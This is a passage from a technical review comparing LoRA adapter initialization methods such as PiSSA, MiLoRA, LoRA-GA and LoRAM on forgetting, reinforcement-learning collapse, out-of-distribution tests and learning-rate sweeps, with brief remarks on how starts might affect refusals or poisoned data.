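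The same numbers are evidence against the idea that MiLoRA forgets less because it avoids the strong directions of the pretrained weights. MiLoRA's overlap with the pretrained matrix was 1.9, about the same as LoRA's. In thousands of dimensions, a random start already misses most of the strong directions, so avoiding them on purpose gains little. MiLoRA's smaller weight change more likely explains its lower forgetting, at least in that matrix.

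The forgetting test used only the settings under which PiSSA was also the least accurate. PiSSA might have forgotten less at the lower learning rate, where it was the most accurate. The test measured predictions on Wikipedia text, which provide little evidence about refusals. Later studies of safety-oriented starts measured refusals, using PiSSA as a baseline.

### Collapse under reinforcement learning

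All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead answers each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared these starts with standard LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Before training, the model averaged 40.5 percent on six math benchmarks. Standard LoRA raised the average to 42.5 percent, while MiLoRA lowered it to 18.0 percent. PiSSA lowered it to 0.2 percent, nearly eliminating an ability the model had before training.

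Yin and colleagues blame the choice of directions. Earlier work had found that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly changes weights outside the strongest components, which PiSSA trains. If so, MiLoRA should do well, but it didn't. They argue that its starting values are so close to zero that the gradient soon pulls training back to the strong directions.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model in 2026 and disputed the second half of that explanation. MiLoRA's starting product had an average size of 5.11, which is not close to zero, while standard LoRA starts with a product of exactly zero and trains stably. They instead tracked the KL divergence, which measures how much an update shifts the model's output probabilities. The training algorithms rely on small shifts, and the shifts were much larger under PiSSA and MiLoRA than under standard LoRA.

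Their main theorem compares PiSSA with the singular-vector version of OLoRA. The proof applies the two-term step formula, −η(G AᵀA + BBᵀG), to the starting matrices and splits the gradient G into perpendicular pieces, one for each pair of an output direction ui and an input direction vj. PiSSA multiplies a piece by σi if ui is among the r strongest output directions, and adds σj if vj is among the r strongest input directions. OLoRA follows the same rule with 1 in place of each singular value. Every singular value that PiSSA keeps is at least σr, so every PiSSA multiplier is at least σr times OLoRA's. Because the pieces are perpendicular, the same holds for the whole change:

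size of PiSSA's first change ≥ σr × size of OLoRA's first change,

apart from terms in η². In the 2-by-2 example σr is 9, and the ratio is exactly 9.

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW. AdamW's first step doesn't square the size of the starting matrices, so the ratio should be closer to √σr, or 3 in the example, which is still large when σr is large. A second theorem, which Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, connects the weights to the outputs. If an update keeps the KL divergence below K, and every direction it uses affects the outputs by at least a fixed amount μ, then the weight change can't exceed about √(2K/μ). A start that inflates the weight change is therefore more likely to exceed this limit.

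### What removing the singular values changed

Zhang and colleagues tested three possible causes of the collapse: the learning rate, the directions and the singular values. With a constant learning rate, training collapsed under both PiSSA and MiLoRA. With a decaying rate, MiLoRA's training curve came close to standard LoRA's, but PiSSA still collapsed late in training. Dropping the singular values almost eliminated the collapse under MiLoRA but only delayed and weakened it under PiSSA, so the strong directions were more prone to collapse even without their singular values.

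The MiLoRA result is harder to explain than Zhang and colleagues suggest. A starting product of size 5.11 at rank 16 implies singular values of about 1.3, so replacing them with 1 should barely change the first step. Either a few layers with much larger singular values caused the collapse, or something other than the singular values did.

They then proposed two new starts that also set B back to zero. LoRA-RLPO sets A0 to the r strongest input directions, and LoRA-RLMO sets it to the r weakest. Both leave out the singular values. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks. The smaller model was trained with a decaying learning rate, and its figures include the standard deviation across seeds.

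| Start | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 62.4 ± 3.0 | 30.4 |
| PiSSA | 4.6 ± 3.3 | 24.7 |
| MiLoRA | 51.7 ± 1.0 | 26.7 |
| LoRA-RLPO (strongest directions) | 65.0 ± 0.6 | 36.0 |
| LoRA-RLMO (weakest directions) | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 32.4 |

Seed noise can't explain PiSSA's collapse on the smaller model, but it could explain much of LoRA-RLPO's 2.6-point lead over standard LoRA there. That lead is wider on the 7B model. These scores aren't comparable with those of Yin and colleagues. According to the paper's appendix, a competition problem counts as solved if any of 16 or 32 attempts succeeds.

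Zhang and colleagues justify the new starts with a bound on the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the bound gives no reason to prefer orthonormal rows in A0 (perpendicular and of length one) to random ones. The start affects the bound only through the spectral norm of I − A0ᵀA0, which is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. This norm is never below 1, and it equals 1 whenever no singular value of A0 exceeds √2. Orthonormal rows meet that condition, but so does the standard random start, whose singular values lie between about 0.9 and 1.1 at rank 16 and a width of 1,536. Even A0 = 0 meets it, although an adapter with both matrices at zero can't train.

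The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues also tried orthonormal rows unrelated to the pretrained weights, such as cosine waves of different frequencies. These beat standard LoRA on most benchmarks and did about as well as LoRA-RLMO, which uses the weak directions, so the weak directions had no visible advantage over arbitrary ones. LoRA-RLPO, which uses the strong directions, did better than all of them. The same directions led to collapse under PiSSA, but LoRA-RLPO starts B at zero and leaves out the singular values.

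### From supervised results to reinforcement learning

PiSSA's ranking in supervised fine-tuning did not hold under reinforcement learning. A higher learning rate was not the reason, because both reinforcement-learning studies used 0.00001 in their main comparisons, while Meng and colleagues used 0.00002 in their supervised runs.

A more likely reason is that supervised training can recover from a bad step. The target answers stay fixed, so if an update overshoots, the next gradient points back toward them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a damaged model produces worse data. DAPO, the algorithm used in the 1.5B experiments, also skips any problem on which all attempts are right or all are wrong, so a model that fails every problem gets no training signal.

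The two new starts can be compared more directly, because Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7B model both ways. On GSM8K, the weak directions did better after supervised training (33.6 percent against 29.7) and the strong directions did better after reinforcement learning (85.3 percent against 74.3). The reversal is uncertain, since the 74.3 percent result has a standard deviation of 12.3 points. PiSSA and MiLoRA were not part of the supervised runs, so the evidence on them still comes from different models and data.

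The 7B results also show that a single benchmark can miss the damage. PiSSA's score on MATH500, a set of harder problems, was close to standard LoRA's and varied by only 1.1 points across seeds, but its score on the easier GSM8K had a standard deviation of 44.0 points. An initialization that preserves refusals in supervised fine-tuning would need to be tested separately under reinforcement learning, with more than one seed.

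### Inputs unlike the training data

Few studies test these starts on out-of-distribution inputs, and the clearest evidence comes from vision models. Yun and colleagues used MiLoRA's formula to adapt DINOv2 for two tasks. They trained the model to label the parts of street scenes in video-game images, then tested it on photographs of real streets. They also trained it to detect objects on sunny days, then tested it at night and in rain and fog. The scores are averages over the unfamiliar conditions.

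| Trained part of the model | Street scenes | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| Strongest components, early layers frozen | 66.1 | 53.0 |
| Standard LoRA | 66.9 | 53.3 |
| Weakest components, early layers frozen | 67.7 | 53.8 |

As in the forgetting results, starting from the weakest components did best, and starting from the strongest did worse than standard LoRA. The differences are small, and the LoRA adapters had more trainable parameters. The complete SoMA method, which also reduces weight decay during training, scored 54.3 on detection in unfamiliar weather, a point higher than LoRA. On sunny images like those in training, LoRA scored slightly higher, 69.6 to 69.4.

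The learning rate could explain some of the gap between starts from strong and weak components. *RecycleLoRA* (2026), which studies the same kind of street-scene task, reports that the best rate depends on which directions the adapter starts from. Starts from weak directions and random starts both did best at a rate of 0.0001 and got worse at lower rates.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest test for models that produce language, using LLaVA, which answers questions about images. LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA scored 62.9, 60.6 and 62.1 percent on GQA, whose questions were part of the training mix. They scored 47.8, 39.2 and 53.3 percent on VizWiz, which contains photographs and questions from blind people and was not in the mix they describe. The spread was 14 points on VizWiz, compared with about 2 on GQA. All three methods used settings chosen for standard LoRA, so a poorly suited learning rate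 may have lowered PiSSA's score.

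## Starts aligned with the fine-tuning gradient

PiSSA and MiLoRA choose an adapter's starting directions from the pretrained weights alone. Gradient-based methods instead run some of the fine-tuning examples through the model before training, compute the gradient that full fine-tuning would follow, and point the adapter along its largest components. The main purpose is to speed up training. Wang, Yu and Li (2024) found in *LoRA-GA* that a standard adapter typically needed five to six times as many steps as full fine-tuning to reach the same performance at the same learning rate.

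These starts may also affect what a model generalizes. The largest components of the gradient are the changes that would lower the loss fastest on the sampled examples. They could reflect the skill the designer wants to teach, a shortcut that happens to work on those examples, or poisoned data.

### How LoRA-GA chooses its directions

LoRA-GA computes the gradient G of each adapted weight matrix on a sample of training examples. It works backward through the layers and discards each gradient after use, so it needs less memory than the training that follows. It then splits G into components with the singular value decomposition:

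G = σ1u1v1ᵀ + σ2u2v2ᵀ + σ3u3v3ᵀ + …

LoRA-GA sets the rows of A₀ to the first r input directions, v₁ to vᵣ, and the columns of B₀ to the next r output directions, uᵣ₊₁ to u₂ᵣ. It then scales both matrices and, like PiSSA, subtracts their product from the frozen weights. The procedure takes about 75 seconds for Llama 2-7B.

A and B get different directions because the first-step formula, −η(G AᵀA + BBᵀG), has two terms. The first term keeps the components of G whose input directions are in A, which are components 1 to r. The second keeps those whose output directions are in B, which are components r+1 to 2r. Together they reproduce the 2r largest components. Each term has rank at most r, so their sum has rank at most 2r, and by the Eckart–Young theorem no other matrix of that rank is closer to G. If A and B shared r directions, the step would include those components twice and miss the next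 r.

Swapping the two sets of directions between A and B makes no difference in the first step, and it made little in the final result. Llama 2-7B scored 52.8 percent on GSM8K with the stronger set in A, 52.4 percent with it in B and 52.0 percent with a random assignment.

### What a random start discards

For example, a 4-by-4 gradient with 8, 4, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those four entries as its components and a squared length of 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. The table shows how much of that squared length the first step keeps at rank 1 under plain gradient descent.

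| Start | A0 | B0 | Diagonal entries kept | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with one random A | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | zero | a quarter of each | 25% |
| LoRA-GA | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 8 and 4 | 94% |
| Same direction in both | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 8, counted twice | 75% |

The random start in the table is typical, since a random direction in four dimensions keeps a quarter of the gradient on average. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a rank-1 random start would keep only about 0.02 percent on average. The random start in the table shrinks all four diagonal entries equally. It also adds off-diagonal changes, because A0 mixes all four inputs. LoRA-GA keeps the two largest entries whole and drops the other two.

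LoRA-GA closely matches full fine-tuning only for small steps. The first step changes both A and B, and the product of those changes adds a term proportional to η². With η = 0.1 in the example, LoRA-GA changes the first two diagonal entries by 0.8 and 0.4, as intended, but also changes an off-diagonal entry by 0.32. With η = 0.01, the unwanted change is only 0.003. He and colleagues point out that this limits the learning rates at which LoRA-GA works as designed. The match is also looser under Adam.

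### Direction and scale

Wang, Yu and Li trained Llama 2-7B on 100,000 math examples with rank-8 adapters, varying the directions and the scale of the initialization separately.

| Start | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random A, zero B (standard) | 42.1 |
| Random A and B | 38.2 |
| Random A and B, rescaled | 42.8 |
| Gradient directions | 46.7 |
| Gradient directions, rescaled (LoRA-GA) | 53.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 54.2 |

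Compared with starting both matrices at random, using the gradient directions added 8.4 points, rescaling added 4.6, and doing both added 15.4, more than the sum of the separate gains. The rescaled versions also multiply BA by a larger constant, so part of their gain could come from larger steps. Wang, Yu and Li note that the scaling helps mainly at the low learning rates typical of full fine-tuning. Any difference in behavior between LoRA-GA and a standard start could therefore come from scale, direction or both.

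GSM8K accuracy depended surprisingly little on how well the sample represented the data. With a sample of 8 examples, 74 percent of the gradient's entries had the same sign as in a gradient from 2,048 examples (50 percent would be expected by chance), and accuracy was 52.8 percent. With 256 examples, 93 percent of the signs matched, and accuracy was 53.2 percent.

### LoRA-One's objection

Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025) argue in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* that LoRA-GA gives B the wrong directions. They analyze a linear model in which the new task requires an unknown low-rank change Δ to the weights. From the standard start, B moves only within the output directions of the first full gradient. If A starts small enough, it gradually turns toward that gradient's input directions.

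Their alternative, LoRA-One, initializes both A and B with the gradient's r strongest directions, so B0A0 is proportional to the best rank-r approximation of the gradient. In the linear model, this product is already close to Δ before training, provided there is enough well-behaved data and the sign is chosen to lower the loss. LoRA-GA instead initializes B with directions r+1 to 2r. If Δ has rank r, the gradient has no component along those directions, and Zhang, Liu and Chen warn that B may never leave them. In their simulation with 100-by-100 weights and a rank-4 change, LoRA-GA's error stayed high throughout training, while LoRA-One's fell.

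He et al. doubt that the objection applies to LoRA-GA, because the theorem about B assumes that B starts at zero, and LoRA-GA starts it elsewhere. The first-step formula supports their doubt, since it gives LoRA-GA's first change to B as −ηGA0ᵀ, which lies entirely in the r strongest output directions. The unhelpful directions are in B's starting value, B0, and the frozen weights cancel the product B0A0. The simulation's error measure also fits LoRA-GA poorly, because it compares BA with Δ, while LoRA-GA changes the weights by BA − B0A0.

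On real models, the choice of directions made a smaller difference. Zhang, Liu and Chen trained T5-Base from both starts with the same optimizer at rank 8. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, LoRA-One scored 80.8 percent and LoRA-GA 80.6. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, LoRA-One scored 87.5 and LoRA-GA 85.3. LoRA-One's lead on GSM8K at rank 128 was larger, 58.1 to 55.1, but in that test it also used preconditioning, which rescales the gradients for A and B.

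The two methods also handle the starting product differently. In LoRA-One's theory, it is a useful first step that should stay in the model, but the practical algorithm in the February 2025 paper subtracts it. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) describes LoRA-One as leaving it in. Leaving the product in changes the model before training begins, and may change its refusals too.

### Gradients from more than one step

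The first gradient describes the loss only at the pretrained weights, which soon change during training. He and Fan's LoRA-GA² instead averages gradients over 64 steps of full fine-tuning with a memory-saving optimizer, then restores the original weights. The averaged gradient determines the starting directions for both matrices and the rank of each layer. Layers get a higher rank if they strongly affect the loss and their gradients spread over many directions.

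To test whether following the path matters, He and Fan computed gradients on the same number of batches with the weights held fixed. Llama 3.1-8B then scored 72.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of math problems, compared with 73.9 for the full method. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the scores were almost identical (49.7 with fixed weights and 49.9 with the full method).

LoRA-GA² leaves the initial product of its adapter matrices in the model. To choose the product's size, He and Fan shrink it until the fine-tuning loss is lower with the adapter than without it. This check can miss damage to the model's refusals, as can any check on the fine-tuning loss.

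Zheng and Proutiere tested their own initialization with the product left in and with it removed, which is the more cautious choice. Leaving it in lowered Llama 2-7B's accuracy from 56.1 to 53.4 percent on GSM8K and from 45.5 to 43.7 percent on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

### Sensitivity and curvature

FILet, the method introduced in *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026), uses gradients for almost the opposite purpose. It trains the directions to which the task loss is least sensitive. Feng, Lin and Kao reason that the sensitive directions already hold knowledge the task needs and should therefore stay frozen.

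FILet measures sensitivity with Fisher information, which is based on squared gradients. Each candidate pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, both derived from the pretrained weights. Its score is

(average of (v · x)²) × (average of (u · g)²),

where x is an input to the layer and g is the gradient at the layer's output. The first factor is large if the data often use the input direction, and the second is large if changes along the output direction affect the loss. FILet estimates both from 320 examples and starts the adapter in the r lowest-scoring directions.

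In a preliminary experiment, Feng and colleagues divided Llama 2-7B's singular directions into 32 groups and trained an adapter initialized from each. Adapters initialized from groups with low Fisher scores tended to do better on two question-answering tasks, while singular values predicted the results less well. Small starting values also consistently led to better results than large ones.

This idea resembles MiLoRA's search for unused capacity in the weights, but it poses a particular safety risk. FILet measures sensitivity only on the fine-tuning data. If those data contain no harmful requests, a direction that matters only for refusals will look unimportant, and FILet may choose it for training. Including refusal examples in the data used to measure sensitivity might prevent this.

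Like LoRA-GA, Zheng and Proutiere's CG-LoRA aims to imitate full fine-tuning, but it tries to match the model's predictions instead of its weight changes. A component of the gradient can be large just because its input is large in most examples. CG-LoRA corrects for this by whitening the gradient, which means dividing each direction by its typical strength in the data.

In the 4-by-4 example, suppose the first input is typically four times as large as the others and all outputs matter equally. Whitening changes the entries from 8, 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 4, 2 and 1, so the second component becomes the strongest. Whitening could therefore demote a shortcut that depends on a prominent input feature, but it would do less to demote one that depends on a faint but highly predictive feature.

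### Why an aligned start might favor shortcuts

Suppose the 8 in the example represents a shortcut, such as answering "yes" whenever a question contains a certain word, and the 2 represents the rule the designer wants to teach. Full fine-tuning initially favors the shortcut four to one. A random start keeps that ratio on average, because it shrinks both components equally. At rank 1, the first step of LoRA-GA keeps the full shortcut component and omits the rule. This effect is weaker at higher ranks, since LoRA-GA keeps more components (16 at rank 8).

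Poisoned examples could influence the starting weights in the same way. If 1 percent of the data are poisoned, a random sample of 8 examples has a 92 percent chance of containing none, and a sample of 64 has a 53 percent chance. LoRA-GA² uses 64 batches, which would include about 41 poisoned examples if each batch contained 64 examples. These could have a disproportionately large effect if they all push the weights in the same direction while the gradients of ordinary examples partly cancel.

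There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The largest component of the gradient may correspond to the intended skill, in which case a random start discards most of that component too. Both starts train on the same data, so any later gradient toward the shortcut affects both. An adapter that learns slowly may never learn more than the easiest pattern.

Zhang, Liu and Chen's results on MRPC fit this last possibility. About 68.4 percent of the pairs in its development set are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 68.4 percent. T5-Base got the same score after one step of full fine-tuning, which suggests that the model learned little from the first gradient beyond the more common answer. Standard LoRA also scored 68.4 percent, after a full pass over the data. LoRA-GA, which is initialized from a similar first gradient, reached 85.3 percent.

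The opposite happened when Zheng and Proutiere fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on CoLA. LoRA-GA scored 69.1 percent with all three seeds, about what a model would score by calling every sentence grammatical, while an adapter with a random start scored 78.5. They attribute this to noisy early gradients. RoBERTa needs a new output layer for each task, and the first gradient partly reflects that layer's random starting values. LoRA-One had the same problem on QNLI, a test of whether a passage answers a question, where it averaged 63.7 percent with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. An aligned start can thus help a model escape a simple shortcut or keep it stuck in one, possibly depending on the quality of the first gradient.

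### Tests beyond the training task

Zheng and Proutiere also ran something close to an out-of-distribution test, training Llama 2-7B on 52,000 general instructions and testing it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The table also includes GSM8K, for which they trained the model on math. The adapters had rank 8 and were applied to only two of the attention matrices. The random start was rsLoRA, which is standard LoRA with a larger constant multiplying BA.

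| Start | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random (rsLoRA) | 45.0 ± 0.5 | 50.6 ± 0.2 |
| LoRA-GA | 25.7 ± 1.3 | 43.7 ± 0.8 |
| LoRA-One | 45.2 ± 0.2 | 52.2 ± 0.3 |
| CG-LoRA, starting product removed | 45.5 ± 0.2 | 56.1 ± 0.2 |

MMLU questions have four options, so LoRA-GA did about as well as guessing. The methods reached similar final training losses, so the collapse wasn't visible in the training loss. Alignment alone can't explain it, because LoRA-One also uses the strongest gradient directions and lost no accuracy. A poorly suited learning rate or scale is a plausible cause, since LoRA-GA also did worse than the random start on GSM8K here, whereas Wang, Yu and Li found that it did better. The low score might also reflect trouble with the answer format rather than lost knowledge.

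A second study, *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026), reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA-GA lost more of their pretrained knowledge than those fine-tuned with MiLoRA. Its proposed explanations are that the sampled examples bias the start toward the new task and that nothing limits how large the weight changes grow. It also notes that full fine-tuning tends to cause more forgetting than LoRA, so a start designed to imitate full fine-tuning may do the same. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weight changes' direction from the effect of their size.

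No published work seems to have tested these starts on refusals, planted shortcuts or poisoned data. Refusals are a particular concern because Qi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened them, and LoRA-GA imitates the first step of full fine-tuning. Wang, Yu and Li removed answers beginning with "Sorry" or "As an AI" from their chat data, which probably left few refusals in the sample that set the starting directions. They measured only the quality of the resulting model's answers. He and Fan used the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, which had no safety training for fine-tuning to weaken.

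To test the shortcut hypothesis, an experimenter could plant a shortcut in a dataset and train two LoRA-GA adapters on it, one with a start computed from the full dataset and the other from only the examples without the shortcut. Both would need the same starting scale, a tuned learning rate and several seeds. If the first adapter relied more on the shortcut at the same training loss, the starting directions would be the likely cause. The same design would work for refusals, with harmful requests and refusals added only to the sample used to compute the start.

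## Comparisons that tune the learning rate for every start

Most of the experiments that favored a computed start used the same learning rate for every start, so its advantage could come from the start's directions or only from larger weight changes. If the larger changes explain it, a random start with a higher learning rate should do just as well.

### How scale and learning rate trade off

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* that the size of the weight change, measured as the mean of its squared entries, explains most of the benefit of starts built from singular values. They are a different group from the one that studied these starts under reinforcement learning.

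They begin by noting that, in any training run with Adam, multiplying both A's starting values and A's learning rate by k, while dividing the constant in front of BA by k, leaves the weight changes exactly the same, apart from rounding and a tiny stabilizing term in Adam. The same holds for B. Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate has to be multiplied by k² instead.

At the standard start B is zero, so rescaling it changes nothing, and quadrupling the scaling constant is the same as quadrupling B's learning rate. From this start, rsLoRA's larger constant therefore has the same effect as LoRA+'s higher learning rate for B.

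The equivalence also shows how a larger start differs from a higher learning rate. Under Adam, doubling A0 at the standard start has the same effect as doubling B's learning rate and halving A's, so B learns faster and A turns away from its starting direction more slowly. Raising the single rate that A and B usually share speeds up both. Tuning that rate can fix updates that are too small, but it can't reproduce the balance between A and B that comes with a larger start. That balance determined the answer on the new input in the three-number example.

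The group also estimated that, for a square layer, the mean squared weight change initially grows 2s̄² times as fast under PiSSA as under a standard start, where s̄ is the average of the r largest singular values. If s̄ is 3, the factor is 18. This estimate is rough because the derivation treats gradients as independent random noise, whereas real gradients tend to point in similar directions from step to step.

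### A cheap basis of the same size

If size is what matters, other vectors should work as well as the singular vectors. Zhang and colleagues propose LoRAM, a start that fills both adapter matrices with sine waves of different frequencies. The waves are perpendicular to one another, and only their overall scale depends on the pretrained weights. At rank 16 in a layer of width 4,096, the mean squared entry of the two matrices' starting product is one third of the pretrained matrix's.

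The table shows GSM8K accuracy, averaged over three runs, for LLaMA 2-7B trained on 100,000 math examples. Training used the settings from the PiSSA paper, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128.

| Start | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| Standard LoRA, larger constant (rsLoRA) | 39.0 | 50.4 |
| MiLoRA | 29.7 | 39.8 |
| PiSSA | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| LoRAM | 40.3 | 51.1 |

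LoRAM matches or beats PiSSA without using singular vectors. In the rsLoRA row, a larger scaling constant alone recovers nearly all of PiSSA's advantage at rank 128 and outperforms PiSSA at rank 16.

In a second experiment, the group built a sine-wave start for each computed start, with a product of the same size, and compared average accuracy over two ranks and four math and coding benchmarks. Replacing MiLoRA's directions changed the average from 21.1 to 21.2, and replacing PiSSA's lowered it from 25.0 to 24.3. Replacing LoRA-GA's lowered it much more, from 27.4 to 23.6. At rank 16, LoRA-GA's GSM8K score fell from 45.7 to 30.9, slightly below standard LoRA.

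Zhang and colleagues argue that LoRA-GA fits their account after all, because its directions produce the largest possible gradients for A and B. Their proof doesn't quite cover LoRA-GA. In the proof, both matrices get the r strongest gradient directions, while LoRA-GA gives B the next r. They are still right that two starts of equal size can produce updates of very different sizes if one overlaps more with the gradient, so matching the size of the starts doesn't match the size of the updates. Every start also ran at the same learning rate, so the experiment can't show whether the sine waves would have caught up with LoRA-GA at a higher one.

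### Each start at its own best rate

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, ran the learning-rate sweeps that most earlier papers had left out. They first reviewed 64 papers that proposed improvements to LoRA and found that 46 had tested standard LoRA at a fixed learning rate. Only one had varied the learning rate, batch size and rank.

They then compared standard LoRA with nine variants. Five change the initialization: PiSSA, MiLoRA, the QR version of OLoRA, LoRA-GA, and random values in both matrices. The other four change the adapter's structure or the optimizer. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and the tasks included math, coding and commonsense questions. Each sweep tried four learning rates per factor of ten, over a range wide enough to include every method's best rate. For some combinations of model and task, they also varied the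 batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. They ran all ten methods on math with Qwen3 and on commonsense questions with Gemma, and fewer methods on the other combinations.

The table gives average accuracy on two math benchmarks at rank 128, with each start's best learning rate in parentheses. The Llama figures are for a batch size of 128, and the others are for 64.

| Start | Qwen3-0.6B, best | Gemma-3-1B, best | Llama-2-7B at 0.00002 | Llama-2-7B, best |
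|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 49.6 (0.0002) | 20.5 (0.0006) | 22.7 | 35.7 (0.0006) |
| Random A and B | 49.3 (0.0001) | 21.0 (0.0006) | 22.0 | 35.6 (0.0006) |
| MiLoRA | 49.2 (0.00006) | 20.0 (0.0004) | 22.1 | 35.2 (0.0006) |
| PiSSA | 49.4 (0.00002) | 20.7 (0.0002) | 29.8 | 35.3 (0.0002) |

At a learning rate of 0.00002, which the PiSSA paper used, PiSSA leads standard LoRA by 7.1 points on Llama-2-7B. When each start uses its own best rate, PiSSA trails by 0.3. In the same sweep, with a batch size of 16, PiSSA leads by 4.1 points at 0.00002 but trails by 7.2 at 0.00036. The opposite results in the PiSSA and MiLoRA papers are consistent with this reversal.

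LoRA-GA and OLoRA follow the same pattern. On Qwen3, their best learning rates were about 18 times lower than standard LoRA's, and the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. LoRA-GA came second, 0.02 points behind the leader, and OLoRA came last. With Gemma, every method peaked at about 37 percent on commonsense questions.

The gaps that remain are hard to tell from noise. The Qwen3 and Gemma figures average three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.8 points in the table, but each Llama figure is a single run. Each peak is also the highest of at least nine test scores, which slightly inflates the result for every start. At rank 128, the largest gap in the other Llama comparisons was 1.8 points, for math on the 13B model. Some gaps were larger at lower ranks. For coding on Llama-2-7B at rank 32, for example, standard LoRA peaked at 37.7 percent and PiSSA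 at 35.0 percent.

Rank may slightly affect how PiSSA compares with standard LoRA. On Gemma math, PiSSA trailed by up to 1.7 points at ranks of 32 and below, then led by 0.2 to 0.3 points at ranks 128 and 256. On Llama-2-7B at rank 8, it trailed by about one point in math and two in coding. PiSSA trailed at low rank on both models, which suggests a real effect, though a much smaller one than the leads reported in the original papers.

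Lee and colleagues attribute the different best learning rates to the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Higher curvature makes large steps more likely to overshoot. In a simple bowl-shaped loss with a maximum curvature of λ, plain gradient descent diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/λ. On Qwen3, PiSSA began at about 10 times the curvature of standard LoRA, and LoRA-GA and OLoRA began at up to 100 times. Methods with higher curvature generally had lower best learning rates, but not in proportion, perhaps because the runs used AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Measuring the curvature of one layer takes about ten minutes on a single GPU, so experimenters can use it to choose where to begin a learning-rate sweep.

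Some computed starts may still have an advantage. Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA-One, but they note that its developers reported a gain of about 2 percent over standard LoRA on Llama after a thorough learning-rate sweep.

### The same result from a second benchmark

The unified benchmark by He and colleagues supports these findings on another model. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 math examples at rank 8, with eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.1 percent on GSM8K and standard LoRA scored 52.8. At higher rates, this lead disappeared. LoRA+ had the best score overall, at 75.6 percent, and standard LoRA reached 75.5. On a coding benchmark, only two of the variants beat standard LoRA, both by small margins, and neither was a new initialization method. He and colleagues report the same trend for language understanding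 and image classification.

Their explanation is close to LoRAM's. LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times larger than standard LoRA's, which helps when other training settings keep the weights from moving far enough. A low learning rate can do this, as can a large batch size, which leaves fewer steps. With a batch size of 256, standard LoRA fell from 72.7 to 65.3 percent, while LoRA-GA still performed well. A comparison that tunes the learning rate could therefore still favor one start if the batch size is unsuitable.

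LoRA-GA was also sensitive to dropout, which randomly switches off some of the adapter's inputs during training. Adding dropout cut LoRA-GA's score from 72.0 to 51.3 percent but hardly affected most other methods. He and colleagues attribute the drop to LoRA-GA computing its starting gradient without dropout and then training with it. They used one fixed seed throughout, so the 0.1-point gap at the top is not meaningful, but a drop of more than 20 points is harder to attribute to chance.

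### Few examples and a well-chosen subspace

The strongest evidence that direction can matter comes from training on very few examples. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) argue that it matters only when labeled examples are scarce relative to the model's width and the starting subspace contains the differences that the task depends on.

Their method, PivotLoRA, runs the training examples through the frozen model and records the activations from which the model makes its prediction. It aligns A's rows with the directions in which these activations vary most and sets B to zero. Once, early in training, it replaces A's rows with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace and adjusts B so that the product BA stays the same.

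To measure the second condition, Subedi and colleagues calculate ρ, the share of the spread between the classes' average activations that lies in the starting subspace. For example, if the averages of two classes differ by 3 along one input and by 4 along another, a rank-1 subspace along the first input has ρ = 9/25 = 0.36. In BERT-base, an older text classifier with a width of 768, a random rank-8 subspace captures about 1 percent of the spread on average, while PivotLoRA's subspace captured up to 84 percent.

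PivotLoRA beat standard LoRA in 29 of 30 few-shot settings on BERT-base and ranked best on average among 13 methods. Across seven classification tasks, its gain was closely correlated with ρ (0.93). The gains were largest when the width was more than about 10 times the number of examples, and they shrank with full data sets, where standard LoRA was competitive. Having few examples relative to the width wasn't enough on its own, because PivotLoRA had no clear advantage on a GPT-2 summarization task where that was the case.

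The large sweeps were far from this threshold. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, which has a width of 4,096, on about 100,000 examples, a width-to-examples ratio of 0.04. Even their shortest runs, on Gemma, used 5,000 examples. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since training finds a good solution from almost any start when data is plentiful but may not with 16 examples.

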